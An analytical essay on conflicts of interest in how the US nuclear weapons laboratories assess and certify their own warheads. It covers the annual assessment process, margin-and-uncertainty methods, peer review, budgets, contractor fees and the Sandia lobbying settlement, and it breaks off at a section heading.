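# Conflicts of interest when weapons laboratories certify their own warheads

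## How warheads are certified and what counts as a conflict of interest

Three government laboratories design and maintain US nuclear warheads: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. They also tell the government whether the warheads work. Critics object that the government should not rely on a laboratory's word alone, because the laboratory's budget depends on what it reports. Defenders reply that nobody else knows enough to judge the warheads, and that rivalry and review keep the laboratories honest. The companies that build the most capable AI models are now in a comparable position, because they test their own models and publish their own conclusions.

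### Who does what

A warhead consists of a nuclear explosive package, which produces the energy, and thousands of non-nuclear parts that arm it, fire it and guard against accidents. In *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how three laboratories divide the work. Los Alamos and Livermore design the explosive packages. Sandia engineers most of the other parts and makes the warhead work with the missile or aircraft that carries it.

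The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, funds and oversees the laboratories. Its weapons account was $19.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). Contractors run the laboratories for the NNSA: one consortium at Livermore, another at Los Alamos, and a Honeywell subsidiary at Sandia.

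The military sets the requirements for a warhead. The "military characteristics" state what it must do, such as the yield it must reach, and the "stockpile-to-target sequence" describes the conditions it could face over its lifetime, including accidents. The Air Force and Navy hold the weapons, and US Strategic Command plans their use. Its commander gives a separate yearly opinion on them, but GAO found that the technical advisers behind that opinion are generally retired laboratory or military staff or people who have worked for large defense contractors. This supports the defenders' argument that few people understand these weapons and that many of those who do have worked at the laboratories.

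### Judging a warhead without exploding one

The laboratories carried out their last nuclear test on September 23, 1992. In *Developing the Annual Assessment*, Wallace (2018), then the director of Los Alamos, counts it as the country's 1,030th. The next month President George H. W. Bush signed a law that imposed a nine-month moratorium, and President Clinton extended it until negotiators finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the United States has kept the moratorium as a matter of policy.

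The halt in US nuclear testing may not last. President Trump ordered a return to testing in October 2025, and Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reported that a State Department official had promised tests on an "equal basis" with China and Russia. A month later, another official told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing program would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). The officials' argument concerns what rivals are doing. As for the warheads themselves, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators in May 2026 that "there is no need for explosive testing" to assure reliability, according to Gulf News' *Iran 'weeks away' from nuclear threshold, warns US*.

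Stockpile stewardship, a program of simulation, experiment and inspection that dates from 1993, replaced nuclear testing. For the inspections, technicians pull warheads from the stockpile at random, take them apart and test the pieces. *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, a 2002 study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, gives the sampling rule of the time as 22 warheads of each type every two years, or 21 for types with fewer than 500. The aim was a 90% chance of catching any flaw that affects one warhead in ten. If 10% of the warheads have a flaw, the chance that none of the 22 has it is 0.9 to the 22nd power, or about 10%. The same sample would miss a flaw in 5% of the warheads about one time in three.

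Engineers can still fully test the non-nuclear parts, so they have real failure data for most of the warhead. The National Academies point out that even before 1992, there were far too few nuclear tests to yield a failure rate for the explosive package. The laboratories certified the package as 100 percent certain to reach its specified yield range, provided that the systems feeding and firing it worked, so the warhead's formal reliability figure came entirely from the other parts. They based this certification on a tested design, tight manufacturing, regular inspection and, ultimately, the "informed judgments of a competent technical staff."

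The laboratories have since tried to put numbers on that judgment, using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). For example, the first stage of the explosion, called the primary, must reach a minimum yield to drive the second stage. The margin is the gap between the expected yield and that minimum, and the uncertainty is how far off the estimate of the gap could be. The laboratory wants the margin to be comfortably larger than the uncertainty. Computer models supply much of the input, and scientists check them against data from the old tests.

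Both figures are the laboratory's own estimates. In 2002 the National Academies noted that the minimum yield was in many cases "known only from calculations of uncertain validity." But they judged that none of the designs operated near a catastrophic failure threshold, and they urged simple changes, such as more frequent replacement of the gas that boosts the primary, that would widen the margin without a test. Still, a conflict of interest could do the most damage here, because an outsider can redo the sampling arithmetic but hardly anyone outside Los Alamos and Livermore can redo the physics.

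### Certification and annual assessment

The laboratories distinguish certification from the annual assessment. Certification is the laboratory directors' finding that a warhead type meets its military characteristics, can withstand the conditions in its stockpile-to-target sequence and fits its delivery system. It remains in force until the type is decertified or retired. The annual assessment is a judgment on whether each type still meets the standard of its original certification, and whether a nuclear test is needed to settle a doubt. NNSA and laboratory officials told GAO that the assessment is not a yearly recertification.

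Few people outside the laboratories keep to the distinction between assessing and certifying. When President Clinton created the yearly review in 1995, he called it a "reporting and certification requirement." Congress uses both terms in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 602*, where one section requires "annual assessments" and another refers to "annual certification" and to "recertifying" each warhead type. At the May 2026 hearing, Senator Jack Reed said that the NNSA administrator and the laboratory directors had "consistently certified, for 25 consecutive years" that the country has no technical need to test (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy*, 2026). Wright also spoke of leaders who "again certified" the stockpile, as quoted by the Russian state news agency TASS in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*.

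The habit of calling the yearly review a certification probably goes back to Clinton's reason for wanting it. He supported a test ban on the condition, known as Safeguard F, that he would be prepared to leave the treaty, in consultation with Congress, if the secretaries of Energy and Defense told him that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon. A yearly statement that no such test is necessary therefore serves the same political purpose as a certificate, even if it is called something else.

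Physics Today's *Future of US nuclear weapons a tangle of visions science and money* reports that critics of new warheads ask why the country should spend billions on replacements if the laboratories have certified the existing weapons every year. In the narrower sense of "certified", a type can stay certified while its yearly assessments report more problems and wider uncertainty. A director can therefore say without contradiction that today's warheads work and that the country should start replacing them, but a laboratory that cared mainly about its own future would say the same.

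### Kinds of conflict, and which way they pull

A person has a conflict of interest when others trust them to judge a matter and they stand to gain from a particular answer. The term describes the person's position and does not imply that their judgment is dishonest or wrong.

The simplest kind of conflict of interest is financial. A laboratory's budget may depend on its findings, and so may the fee that NNSA pays the contractor that runs it.

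An institutional conflict of interest concerns a laboratory's survival and mission, and it can exist even if no employee would earn more money. Congress wrote part of this interest into law. The stewardship program is meant to keep the stockpile reliable without underground tests and to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, many of which reside in the laboratories' staff. The National Academies found that the laboratories were struggling to recruit and keep good people, and thought the lack of new weapons to develop was a bigger cause than the lack of tests. A finding that the old warheads need replacing would help the laboratories recruit and keep staff by giving them new weapons to develop.

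Intellectual conflict is attachment to one's own design or method. A physicist who spent twenty years on a warhead may interpret ambiguous data in its favor even without a financial motive. Other conflicts can remain when this one is absent, as with the W80 cruise missile warhead. Livermore took over responsibility for the W80 from Los Alamos in 2005, so the warhead's assessors are no longer defending their own laboratory's design, but they still have an interest in their laboratory's budget and mission.

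These interests can favor opposite conclusions. A weapons laboratory has a reason to declare a warhead sound, because that protects the reputation of the people who designed and certified it, but it also has a reason to report growing doubts, because they support a request for computers, experimental facilities or a new warhead.

There is good evidence that the government takes the second temptation seriously. In yearly instructions that GAO reviewed, NNSA tells the laboratories that their technical reports should not become platforms for advocating particular upgrades, facilities or technologies. The National Academies likewise warned against letting confidence in the stockpile appear to depend on the success of large new machines, whose costs could crowd out basic maintenance. Yet the law requires each director to state every year whether the laboratory's scientific tools are adequate,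 which gives a director who wants better ones an obvious opportunity to ask for them.

A report by Tri-Valley CAREs (2025), a watchdog group in Livermore, goes much further. It dates from the debate over the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a program that Congress started in late 2004, and one of its headings is "Weapons Scientists Have Used False Arguments to Maintain Employment." This charge of dishonesty comes from declared opponents of the program and needs separate proof, because NNSA's instructions show only that the agency saw a temptation.

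The evidence for a pull toward reassurance is more indirect. Under the U.S. Code, a director who discovers a problem with a significant bearing on confidence in a weapon must report it to NNSA as soon as practicable, and NNSA has ten days to pass the report to Congress and the president. Nobody may punish a director for giving a professional view. Congress probably would not have written these rules if it had expected officials to report bad news without them. The rules protect directors against pressure from above but do little about their own reluctance to find fault with their laboratory's work.

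### What a statement is worth

An invented example shows how much an assessor's leanings matter. Imagine 1,000 warhead types, of which 100 have a serious fault. (The real stockpile has only a handful of types. The large number keeps the sums simple.)

A careful assessor reassures the government about 95% of the sound types and 20% of the faulty ones, and raises an alarm about the rest. With 900 sound types and 100 faulty ones, that makes 855 correct reassurances and 20 mistaken ones. After a reassurance, the chance of a fault is therefore 20 in 875, or 2.3%, down from 10%. The alarms cover 80 faulty types and 45 sound ones, so the chance of a fault after an alarm is 64%.

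A second assessor, worried about its reputation, reassures the government about 70% of the faulty types. Of its 925 reassurances, 70 are wrong, so a type it calls sound still has a 7.6% chance of being faulty, and the government has learned very little. A third assessor, which wants a larger budget, raises alarms about 40% of the sound types and 90% of the faulty ones. Only 90 of its 450 alarms (20%) are correct.

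| Invented assessor | Reassures if sound | Reassures if faulty | Chance of a fault after a reassurance | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| Protects its reputation | 95% | 70% | 7.6% | 40% |
| Wants a larger budget | 60% | 10% | 1.8% | 20% |

The last two rows also show the value of a statement against interest, a finding that goes against the interests of the party making it. After a reassurance from the budget-seeker, the remaining risk of a fault is 1.8%, lower than after a reassurance from the careful assessor. After an alarm from the reputation-protector, the chance of a fault is 40%, twice the chance after an alarm from the budget-seeker.

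Only 40% of the reputation-protector's alarms are right, compared with 64% of the careful assessor's, because it hides real faults while raising just as many false alarms. If its reluctance also cut false alarms from 5% of sound types to 1%, 30 of its 39 alarms (77%) would be right. An admission against interest is therefore more reliable than a self-serving claim here, but whether it is more reliable than a neutral opinion depends on how far the interest suppresses false alarms as well as real ones.

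Nobody can fill in this table for the real laboratories. Inspections reveal some of their mistakes, but measuring their error rate on the explosive package would require detonating many warheads. The directors' reports to the president and Congress are classified, so the public learns only the conclusion and has to judge it by who reached it.

It can even be hard to tell which conclusion would serve the laboratories' interests. For twenty-five years they have concluded that no nuclear test is needed. To anyone who thinks they would welcome the work and money of a test program, that conclusion seems to go against their interests. But it can also be seen as serving them, because it vindicates stockpile stewardship, the program that has paid for their supercomputers and giant lasers.

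## The annual assessment and its internal checks

Each year, after drafting and review, the directors conclude that no nuclear test is needed. GAO examined the main documents from 2005 and 2006 and found that each assessment takes about 14 months, so the staff begin a new one before the president has received the previous one.

Technical staff worked on the 2005 assessment from December 2004 to July 2005. The three laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command finished their reports by mid-October. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments, then took until the end of February 2006 to complete a summary.

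### Seven kinds of report

For each warhead type, Los Alamos or Livermore writes a technical report with Sandia. A "red team" of experts from all three laboratories criticizes these reports for the director, who then writes a personal assessment, the annual assessment letter. A panel of advisers reports to the commander of Strategic Command, who also writes an assessment. Each warhead type also has its own joint group of military and NNSA officials, which looks after it and reports on it separately. Finally, the Council assembles a package for the president and Congress, with the directors' letters, the commander's report, its own summary and a joint letter from the secretaries of Energy and Defense.

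Most of these seven opinions depend on the laboratories' technical reports, so they are not independent of one another. The joint groups take much of their material from those reports, and Strategic Command's panel hears briefings from the laboratories. The technical reports summarize other work, and *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020), written at Los Alamos, explains that nobody performs calculations or experiments specially for them. Managers bring together the latest inspections, simulations and investigations of defects, and circulate three drafts between March and July. Livermore, Sandia, NNSA and the military comment on the second draft. Shalles adds that the process "does not involve inter-laboratory peer review, per se," although the reports summarize any such reviews from the past year.

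Relying on the laboratories' routine work saves effort, but it makes the assessment only as thorough as that work. When inspectors find a defect that could matter, the laboratory opens a formal investigation and includes the result in its report. But a doubt that nobody pursued during the year will come up only if a reviewer thinks to raise it.

Officials told GAO that if a fault made a nuclear test necessary, they would notify the secretaries, the president and Congress at once rather than wait for the annual assessment. Before recommending a test, they would consider replacing a part, refurbishing the warhead, retiring some of the weapons or approving an exception to the military requirements. An exception makes a warhead acceptable without changing it, though the military sets the requirements and so presumably has to agree.

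### What the law requires

Congress wrote the assessment into law in 2002. The provision was section 2525 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code until December 2025, when the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved a large body of nuclear weapons law to Title 10. It is now section 6117 of that title, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. The move did not change the directors' duties.

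By December 1 each director must report on every warhead type the laboratory is responsible for. The director must also state whether a nuclear test is necessary, which tests might be useful even if unnecessary, and whether anything has made it harder to judge the weapons accurately. A director who calls for a test must name it and explain why nothing else would settle the problem. The law does not require a similar explanation from a director who concludes that no test is necessary.

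The secretaries of Energy and Defense must send the directors' reports to the president "without change" by February 1, though they may attach comments. The deadline was a month later when GAO described the process. The president has until March 15 to forward everything to Congress, and if he does not, the directors and the commander must brief the defense committees by March 30. So even if a president withheld a report because he disliked its conclusions, he could not lawfully stop the director who wrote it from describing it to Congress two weeks later.

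A rule in the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability* protects directors who give their professional views. According to the code's editorial notes, the rule goes back to a 1997 law. It covers views on laboratory capabilities and infrastructure as well as on warheads, so it protects a director who asks for a new building as fully as one who reports a warhead fault.

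These provisions do less for scientists below the director. Under a separate passage in the U.S. Code, the rules on who may give orders to contractor staff do not stop any employee from communicating technical findings to the Energy Department, the president or Congress. That passage does not itself forbid the employer to retaliate. The U.S. Code (2012) included a finding by Congress that the president needs honest opinions, "including dissenting views," from technical experts. The current section calls for advice given "without regard for politics" but does not mention dissent.

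NNSA's instruction against advocacy has a similar gap. It applies to the technical reports, but GAO mentions no such restriction on the directors' letters, which reach the president. NNSA lets each director decide the letter's format and organization as long as it meets the legal requirements. Shalles writes that the Los Alamos director typically goes beyond those requirements by discussing laboratory programs. The discussion could be useful background or a request for money, but outsiders cannot tell which because the letters are classified.

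### Red teams, INWAP and Strategic Command's advisers

Three groups review the laboratories' conclusions: the red teams, Strategic Command's advisers, and the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process (INWAP), in which Los Alamos and Livermore examine each other's warheads. GAO, Shalles, and the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describe how these reviews work.

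| | Red team | INWAP team | Strategic Command's advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The team, under a charter from the director it reviews | The director under review | The advisers |
| Who pays | It has no budget of its own | Congress, through NNSA | Presumably the Defense Department |
| Who receives the result | The director under review | The director under review | The commander, with copies to both departments |
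| Where the reviewers have worked | All three laboratories; some have retired | The other design laboratory | Mostly the laboratories, the military or large defense contractors |

Laboratory officials told GAO that red team members can interview employees without warning management. But they cannot run experiments or collect data, so they can find gaps in an argument more easily than errors in the underlying measurements. At Los Alamos, the director and senior weapons managers received the red team's findings, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely among the staff.

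INWAP, which the laboratory directors and NNSA devised in 2008, goes deeper because the visiting team builds its own computer model of the warhead and runs its own codes. It is still lighter than the double review of the W76 warhead that the laboratories carried out in the 1990s. No model of an exploding warhead is perfect, so the National Academies value agreement between teams that start from different assumptions. When the teams disagree, they have to find out why, and both understand the weapon better afterward. For example, the two laboratories used fundamentally different methods to work out how plutonium behaves under pressure, and they resolved some long-standing differences by comparing both sets of results with the data.

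The schedule weakens INWAP somewhat. Four Livermore teams review the Los Alamos weapons: the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. According to Shalles, they give preliminary findings to the Los Alamos staff in April, brief the director in August and deliver written reports in December. The director signs the annual letter by September 30, so it draws on the briefing, more than two months before the full written review arrives.

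The U.S. Code requires every director to use a red team but lets NNSA choose whether to set up INWAP teams from the other design laboratory. So NNSA could drop the only one of these checks in which outsiders redo the physics.

Both the red teams and the INWAP teams report to the director of the laboratory they are reviewing. The director must summarize their findings in the annual letter, so the president and Congress read the director's own account of criticism of the laboratory's work.

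Strategic Command's advisers choose the topics for a meeting of about a week each June, where they question the laboratories, NNSA and the military. They then tell the commander how confident they are in each warhead type and where they disagree with the laboratories. Most of them are retired and no longer draw a laboratory salary, which removes one financial conflict of interest. An intellectual conflict can remain, because some of them may have spent their careers on the designs they now review. They also rely largely on what the laboratories present.

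The National Academies found that this review is not as deep as true peer review. They also reported that it had been very valuable, but attributed this opinion to committee members who were associated with the process.

### Where discretion enters the numbers

QMU, which compares a warhead's margin with the uncertainty in that margin, should make these reviews easier, because a critic can dispute a number more precisely than a general expression of confidence. But the experts make several choices before they have a number, as GAO showed in a 2006 review of the method.

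The laboratories begin with a "watch list" of factors they consider most critical to the explosion. For each factor they decide which values are acceptable and which amount to failure. They then calculate the margin, M, and the uncertainty, U, and divide M by U. In 2003 the heads of the weapons programs at Los Alamos and Livermore wrote that they would have confidence in a weapon only if the margin "significantly" exceeded the uncertainty for every critical issue, but they did not define "significantly."

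An invented example shows how much the result can depend on the uncertainty estimate. If the margin is 10 units and the uncertainty is 4, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.5, and the warhead looks safe from failure. If the uncertainty is 12, the ratio is 0.83, so the possible error is larger than the margin.

Suppose the margin is 10 and there are three sources of error, each worth 4 units. A cautious physicist allows for all three going wrong in the same direction and adds them, which gives an uncertainty of 12 and a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 0.83. A colleague argues that the errors are independent and will rarely all go in the same direction, so he uses the usual method for independent errors and takes the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives an uncertainty of 6.9 and a ratio of 1.4. If someone else persuades the group that one of the three sources is negligible,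 the uncertainty falls to 5.7 and the ratio rises to 1.8. All three physicists are using the same data on the same warhead, and none of them needs to be dishonest, but a physicist with a stake in the answer has two or three respectable ways to reach it.

GAO found that the design laboratories were calculating and combining uncertainties differently. For the W80, Livermore listed the credible ways the warhead might fail. For the W76, Los Alamos defined "performance gates," the conditions the explosion has to meet at successive stages. Officials at both laboratories told GAO that QMU applied only to the nuclear explosive package, but Sandia officials replied that they had long used their own version on the other parts.

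NNSA's own science council and JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that advises the government, had each noticed the confusion in an earlier review. Both endorsed QMU and recommended that NNSA define its technical details further. One of them had found "differing and sometimes diverging views of what QMU really was," in GAO's words. NNSA answered that the laboratories were already using the method effectively. Yet it had put QMU's development at 10 percent complete in 2004, and its officials could not show GAO how they measured progress.

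GAO recommended that the laboratories write down an agreed technical description of QMU and reconcile their differences. In January 2009 GAO still listed that recommendation and four others as "in process," meaning it had not yet confirmed what NNSA had done about them. The laboratories may well have settled the matter since.

It is not clear that the two laboratories should agree on every part of the method. A common method lets Congress compare one warhead with another and makes it harder for a laboratory to choose calculations that favor it. But INWAP is valuable because two teams do things differently. If Los Alamos and Livermore combined uncertainties in the same wrong way, neither would be well placed to catch the other's mistake. It probably makes more sense for them to agree on the definitions and the passing mark than on the physics.

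### How much the reviewers catch

Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year that concern nuclear weapons or the related science, according to estimates the laboratories gave the National Academies. About half are internal. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly a quarter include someone from outside the US weapons complex. These figures are rough because the laboratories counted in different ways and "review" covers everything from formal panels to fairly casual consultations with colleagues.

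In one example the laboratories gave the committee, Sandia's staff made a mathematical error involving a safety signal in the system that arms and fires a warhead, and the laboratory's own reviews missed it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found the error, and the Air Force then made changes to limit the problem.

Defenders can fairly count this as a success for peer review, but it also suggests that hundreds of reviews a year can miss a basic error if the reviewers come from the same institution. This matters most at Sandia, because no other American laboratory has the same range of expertise in non-nuclear parts. The committee found that Sandia's reviews of components and subsystems only occasionally included outside experts. Sandia adopted guidance calling for broader participation in September 2014, the same month the committee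 questioned its staff. Sandia's standing team for independent assessments is made up entirely of Sandia employees and reports to the laboratory's director.

All three laboratories gave the committee examples of significant problems that their own staff had found and fixed. But the faults that internal reviewers find are not always repaired. In one case, reviewers found a problem with a component, but their results were not solid enough to convince the production team to spend money on a proper fix. In other cases, the Air Force or Navy decided against a recommended change, possibly because of cost. The laboratories are not to blame for the faults that remain in those cases, but a director still has to decide how much they matter.

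The laboratories supplied these examples themselves. The examples show that peer review sometimes works and that outsiders help, but they don't show how often it fails, because nobody can list the errors that every reviewer missed.

### The case for self-assessment

The best argument for letting the laboratories judge their own warheads is their expertise. A warhead's explosion combines pressures, temperatures and densities found nowhere else in nature, and parts of the process can be tested only with a nuclear explosion. GAO noted that even after about 1,000 nuclear tests, the United States had no complete set of equations describing the explosion. People who have spent decades with the old test data know things that a newcomer could not quickly learn. The National Academies accept this, and even decline to call the laboratories' outside advisory boards peer reviewers, because most of the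 members are not weapons scientists or engineers.

But people without weapons experience have helped. The British reviewer did, and a specialist in nuclear fuel suggested a way to study aging plutonium that both design laboratories adopted. Outsiders can evidently solve a well-defined part of the problem, even if they could not assess a whole warhead.

Secrecy is a weaker argument, because it rules out only reviewers who lack security clearances. GAO's auditors studied the main assessment reports from two cycles, and JASON's scientists examined QMU. Secrecy also doesn't justify letting the laboratory under review choose the reviewers' questions or be the only recipient of their answers.

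Defenders also point to personal accountability. Each director signs a letter that nobody may edit, and some evidence suggests that the directors take this seriously. The Council's summary for 2005 recorded that the Los Alamos and Livermore directors disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and that the directors and the commander of Strategic Command disagreed about the long-term need for nuclear tests.

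Accountability works best when someone can eventually prove the signatory wrong. If a director wrongly vouches for an explosive package, inspections may reveal a physical defect, but without nuclear tests an error in the physics could go undetected for decades. The director would probably have retired by then. Accountability is a better safeguard at Sandia, where engineers can test most of what they vouch for.

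The remaining safeguard is rivalry between the laboratories. Livermore has no reason to protect the reputation of a Los Alamos design, so INWAP works well against a designer's attachment to his own warhead but poorly against the interests that the two laboratories share. Both get their weapons money from NNSA, which also sets the fees of the contractors that run them, and both could gain if Congress decided that old warheads needed more research. Because each laboratory reviews the other, a team that writes a harsh report could also expect one in return.

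INWAP is not very competitive. Some current and former directors told a National Academies committee that it succeeds because it has "no winner and no loser." The results are for the director alone and affect no funding decisions, which the committee thought would make the exchanges more constructive. By contrast, when the laboratories competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting in front of NNSA and Defense Department staff. The criticism improved both designs, but it left ill feeling between the laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that the committee still detected in 2015.

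In the invented example of 1,000 warhead types, 100 of them faulty, the careful assessor passed 855 sound types and 20 faulty ones, so a type that passed had a 2.3% chance of a fault. Suppose a second assessor, equally careful and fully independent, looks at those 875. The second assessor passes 812 of the sound types and 4 of the faulty ones, so a type that passes both assessments has a 0.5% chance of a fault.

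If the second assessor uses the same data and codes and makes exactly the same mistakes, all 875 types pass again and the chance of a fault is still 2.3%, however many such assessors are added. If the second assessor makes only some of the same mistakes and passes 10 of the 20 faulty types, the chance falls to 1.2%.

INWAP probably falls in this middle range. The two laboratories have used different codes and different models of plutonium, but they draw on the same historical tests. Staff and managers now often move between the laboratories, and the Energy Department has encouraged them to share codes. Some observers told the National Academies that this could erode the laboratories' independence, and the committee advised the directors to watch who sits on their review panels. A red team has no other data to use, so it is closer to the assessor who repeats the first one's mistakes, at least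 when those mistakes are in the data.

Disagreement between assessors is also informative. In the invented example, the independent second assessor raises an alarm about 59 of the types that the first one passed, and 16 of those 59 (27%) are faulty. Under INWAP, such a warning goes to the director of the laboratory that first passed the type, and Congress sees only what the director's summary includes.

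Congress could change that without giving up the laboratories' expertise. The same Livermore physicists could review the same Los Alamos warheads, choose their own questions and send their report to the Nuclear Weapons Council and Congress as well as to the director. The competence argument justifies using these physicists, but not letting the director under review control what they examine and who hears about it. Reviewers and designers might speak less freely if a funding decision could follow, and the dispute over the Reliable Replacement Warhead supports that concern to some extent. But it would be a modest step to require that the written INWAP reports go to Congress unaltered, as the secretaries must already send the directors' letters. Congress could then compare each director's summary with the review itself.

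## Laboratory budgets, contractor fees and lobbying

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all depend on the weapons account of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which rose from $19.3 billion in fiscal 2025 to $20.4 billion in fiscal 2026. NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $27.4 billion for fiscal 2027, 35% more than in fiscal 2026. A separate law passed in 2025 gave the weapons program another $3.9 billion, most of which NNSA planned to commit during fiscal 2026. If all of it counts toward that year, the requested increase is about 13%.

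Congress may not provide the money. By July 2026 the House Appropriations Committee had approved only $22.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The committee noted that NNSA still had $2.6 billion uncommitted. The two Armed Services Committees, which authorize spending but do not appropriate money, supported roughly the full request.

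The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) list the department's funding for each laboratory but exclude work the laboratories do for other agencies.

| Laboratory | Total, fiscal 2026 | Weapons share | Total requested, fiscal 2027 | Weapons share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $5.13 billion | 85% | $6.75 billion | 89% |
| Livermore | $2.65 billion | 87% | $3.20 billion | 89% |
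| Sandia | $3.21 billion | 84% | $3.98 billion | 88% |

Sandia also earns an estimated $1.6 billion a year from other agencies, including the Defense Department and the CIA. *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026), a chart by the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, puts weapons at 63% of the lab's 2027 total with that work included. The share is higher at Los Alamos, 86% in the group's chart for that lab, because Los Alamos has only about $225 million of outside work. A cut in weapons spending would therefore hurt Los Alamos more than Sandia.

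In the mid-1990s, after the cuts that followed the Cold War, each laboratory had a budget of very roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Consumer prices have a little more than doubled since then. After adjusting for inflation, Los Alamos's budget is about twice as large as it was, and the other two laboratories' budgets have grown more slowly.

Much of the new money is for manufacturing. Los Alamos would receive $1.7 billion more for weapons work in 2027 than in 2026, including $1.06 billion more for plutonium work, most of it for making pits, the plutonium cores of the primaries. Research, technology and engineering received about a fifth of the laboratory's weapons money in 2026. This budget line includes the experiments and simulations that the laboratory uses to assess warheads, so it is the funding that expressing scientific doubt would most directly increase.

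Doubts about old warheads can also help justify new ones. The W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, brought Los Alamos $367 million and Sandia $219 million in fiscal 2026, and the 2027 request would raise those sums to $478 million and $305 million. These sums give a rough idea of how much a new warhead program is worth to a laboratory. They do not measure what the laboratories gained by expressing doubt, because the military has its own reasons for wanting the W93.

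### Who runs the laboratories and what they earn

The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 and Livermore from 1952. Toward the end, its fee at Los Alamos was about $8 million a year. After a series of security and management failures, the Energy Department put both contracts out to competition. Limited liability companies took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007, with the university as a partner in each alongside Bechtel and other engineering firms. The new company at Los Alamos could earn up to about $79 million a year, depending on its performance.

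AT&T ran Sandia National Laboratories without a fee from 1949 to 1993. Martin Marietta, which soon became part of Lockheed Martin, then took over and ran the laboratories for profit. Honeywell replaced Lockheed Martin in 2017.

Los Alamos and Livermore, which check each other's warheads under INWAP, have two parent organizations in common. In August 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed the University of California and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, among the members of both laboratories' consortia. Neither parent has an obvious reason to want one laboratory to embarrass the other, though the scientists may still be keen rivals. Honeywell runs both Sandia and the Kansas City plant, so Sandia's engineers assess parts that a sister company manufactures.

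NNSA officials grade each laboratory contractor every year against written goals, and the grade determines much of the fee. The goals cover weapons work, other security work, science, operations and leadership. Assessment work counts under the weapons goal, so NNSA pays part of the fee for thorough, timely assessments, regardless of their conclusions.

Other matters can affect the fee far more. In February 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed burst at an underground repository in New Mexico and released radiation. NNSA then withheld about $57 million from the laboratory's contractor, roughly nine-tenths of the fee it could have earned that year. The company later lost the contract. A contractor that wants to protect its profits probably worries more about waste drums and construction delays than about the wording of the annual assessment. The Senate Armed Services Committee has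 asked GAO to review how NNSA uses such incentives, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A laboratory's budget gives it some reason to raise doubts about old warheads, while the fee gives the contractor that runs the laboratory some reason to be reassuring about the warheads it is about to deliver. Suppose a director's doubts about a warhead persuade Congress to fund a $100 million-a-year research program, on which the contractor earns a 2% fee. (Both figures are invented.) The laboratory's scientists gain $100 million worth of work, while the contractor's owners gain $2 million. The owners might lose more than that from one bad performance grade if a fault in a refurbished warhead delays its delivery.

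The director has both interests, as the person who signs the assessment letter to the U.S. president and as president of the company that holds the contract. The letter can embarrass NNSA, which grades the company and decides whether to extend its contract. The law protects directors' opinions, but grading "leadership" involves so much judgment that a director would struggle to prove a lower grade was a punishment.

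The arrangement also has advantages. A director who runs the company can move people and money toward a problem as soon as the staff find it, and cannot claim not to know about the laboratory's work. An outside signatory would have less to lose from giving bad news but would depend on the laboratory for nearly all the information in the letter. One way to reduce the conflict would be to stop basing any of the contractor's fee on assessment work and have someone other than NNSA judge the quality of that work.

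### The Sandia lobbying case

Sandia is the best-documented example of a laboratory contractor using public money to pursue its own interests. In November 2014 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that Sandia Corporation, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that then ran the laboratory, had used federal contract money to try to get its contract extended without competition. Its managers worked with paid consultants on a plan to influence members of Congress and senior officials. The inspector general accepted that Lockheed Martin had a commercial interest in keeping the contract, but objected to using federal funds to pursue that interest.

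In August 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed to pay about $4.8 million to settle Justice Department allegations that, between 2008 and 2012, it had broken the Byrd Amendment, which bars contractors from using federal money to lobby for federal contracts, and had submitted false claims for payment. The company did not admit liability, and no court ruled on the allegations. Lockheed Martin received short extensions of the contract without competition, but NNSA eventually opened it to bids and chose Honeywell.

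The dispute was about who would run Sandia, not whether any warhead worked, but the president of the company that sought the extension was also the director who signed Sandia's annual assessment letter. Anyone who argues that professional pride keeps a laboratory's commercial interests in check has to explain why it did not do so here. Because the letter and the bid came from the same executive office, I find only partly convincing the defense one could offer, that a bid to keep a contract is ordinary corporate behavior, that many people took part in it, and that it tells us little about how physicists and engineers treat their data.

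The government already has rules against such conflicts. All three laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, a legal category for organizations that meet long-term research needs better than government staff or ordinary contractors could. Because these centers have unusual access to government plans and data, federal purchasing rules require them to act objectively, to be "free from organizational conflicts of interest" and to disclose their affairs fully to their sponsors. They may not use that access to compete with private companies.

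These rules suit conflicts such as a parent company wanting inside information to help it win other business. They do much less about a laboratory that recommends research and then carries it out, because giving that advice is part of its job. NNSA, the sponsor, is also an imperfect check on this conflict. It asks Congress for the weapons budget, so it has no strong reason to object when a laboratory finds that the country needs to spend more on weapons science.

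### The critics' case for inspection and replacement

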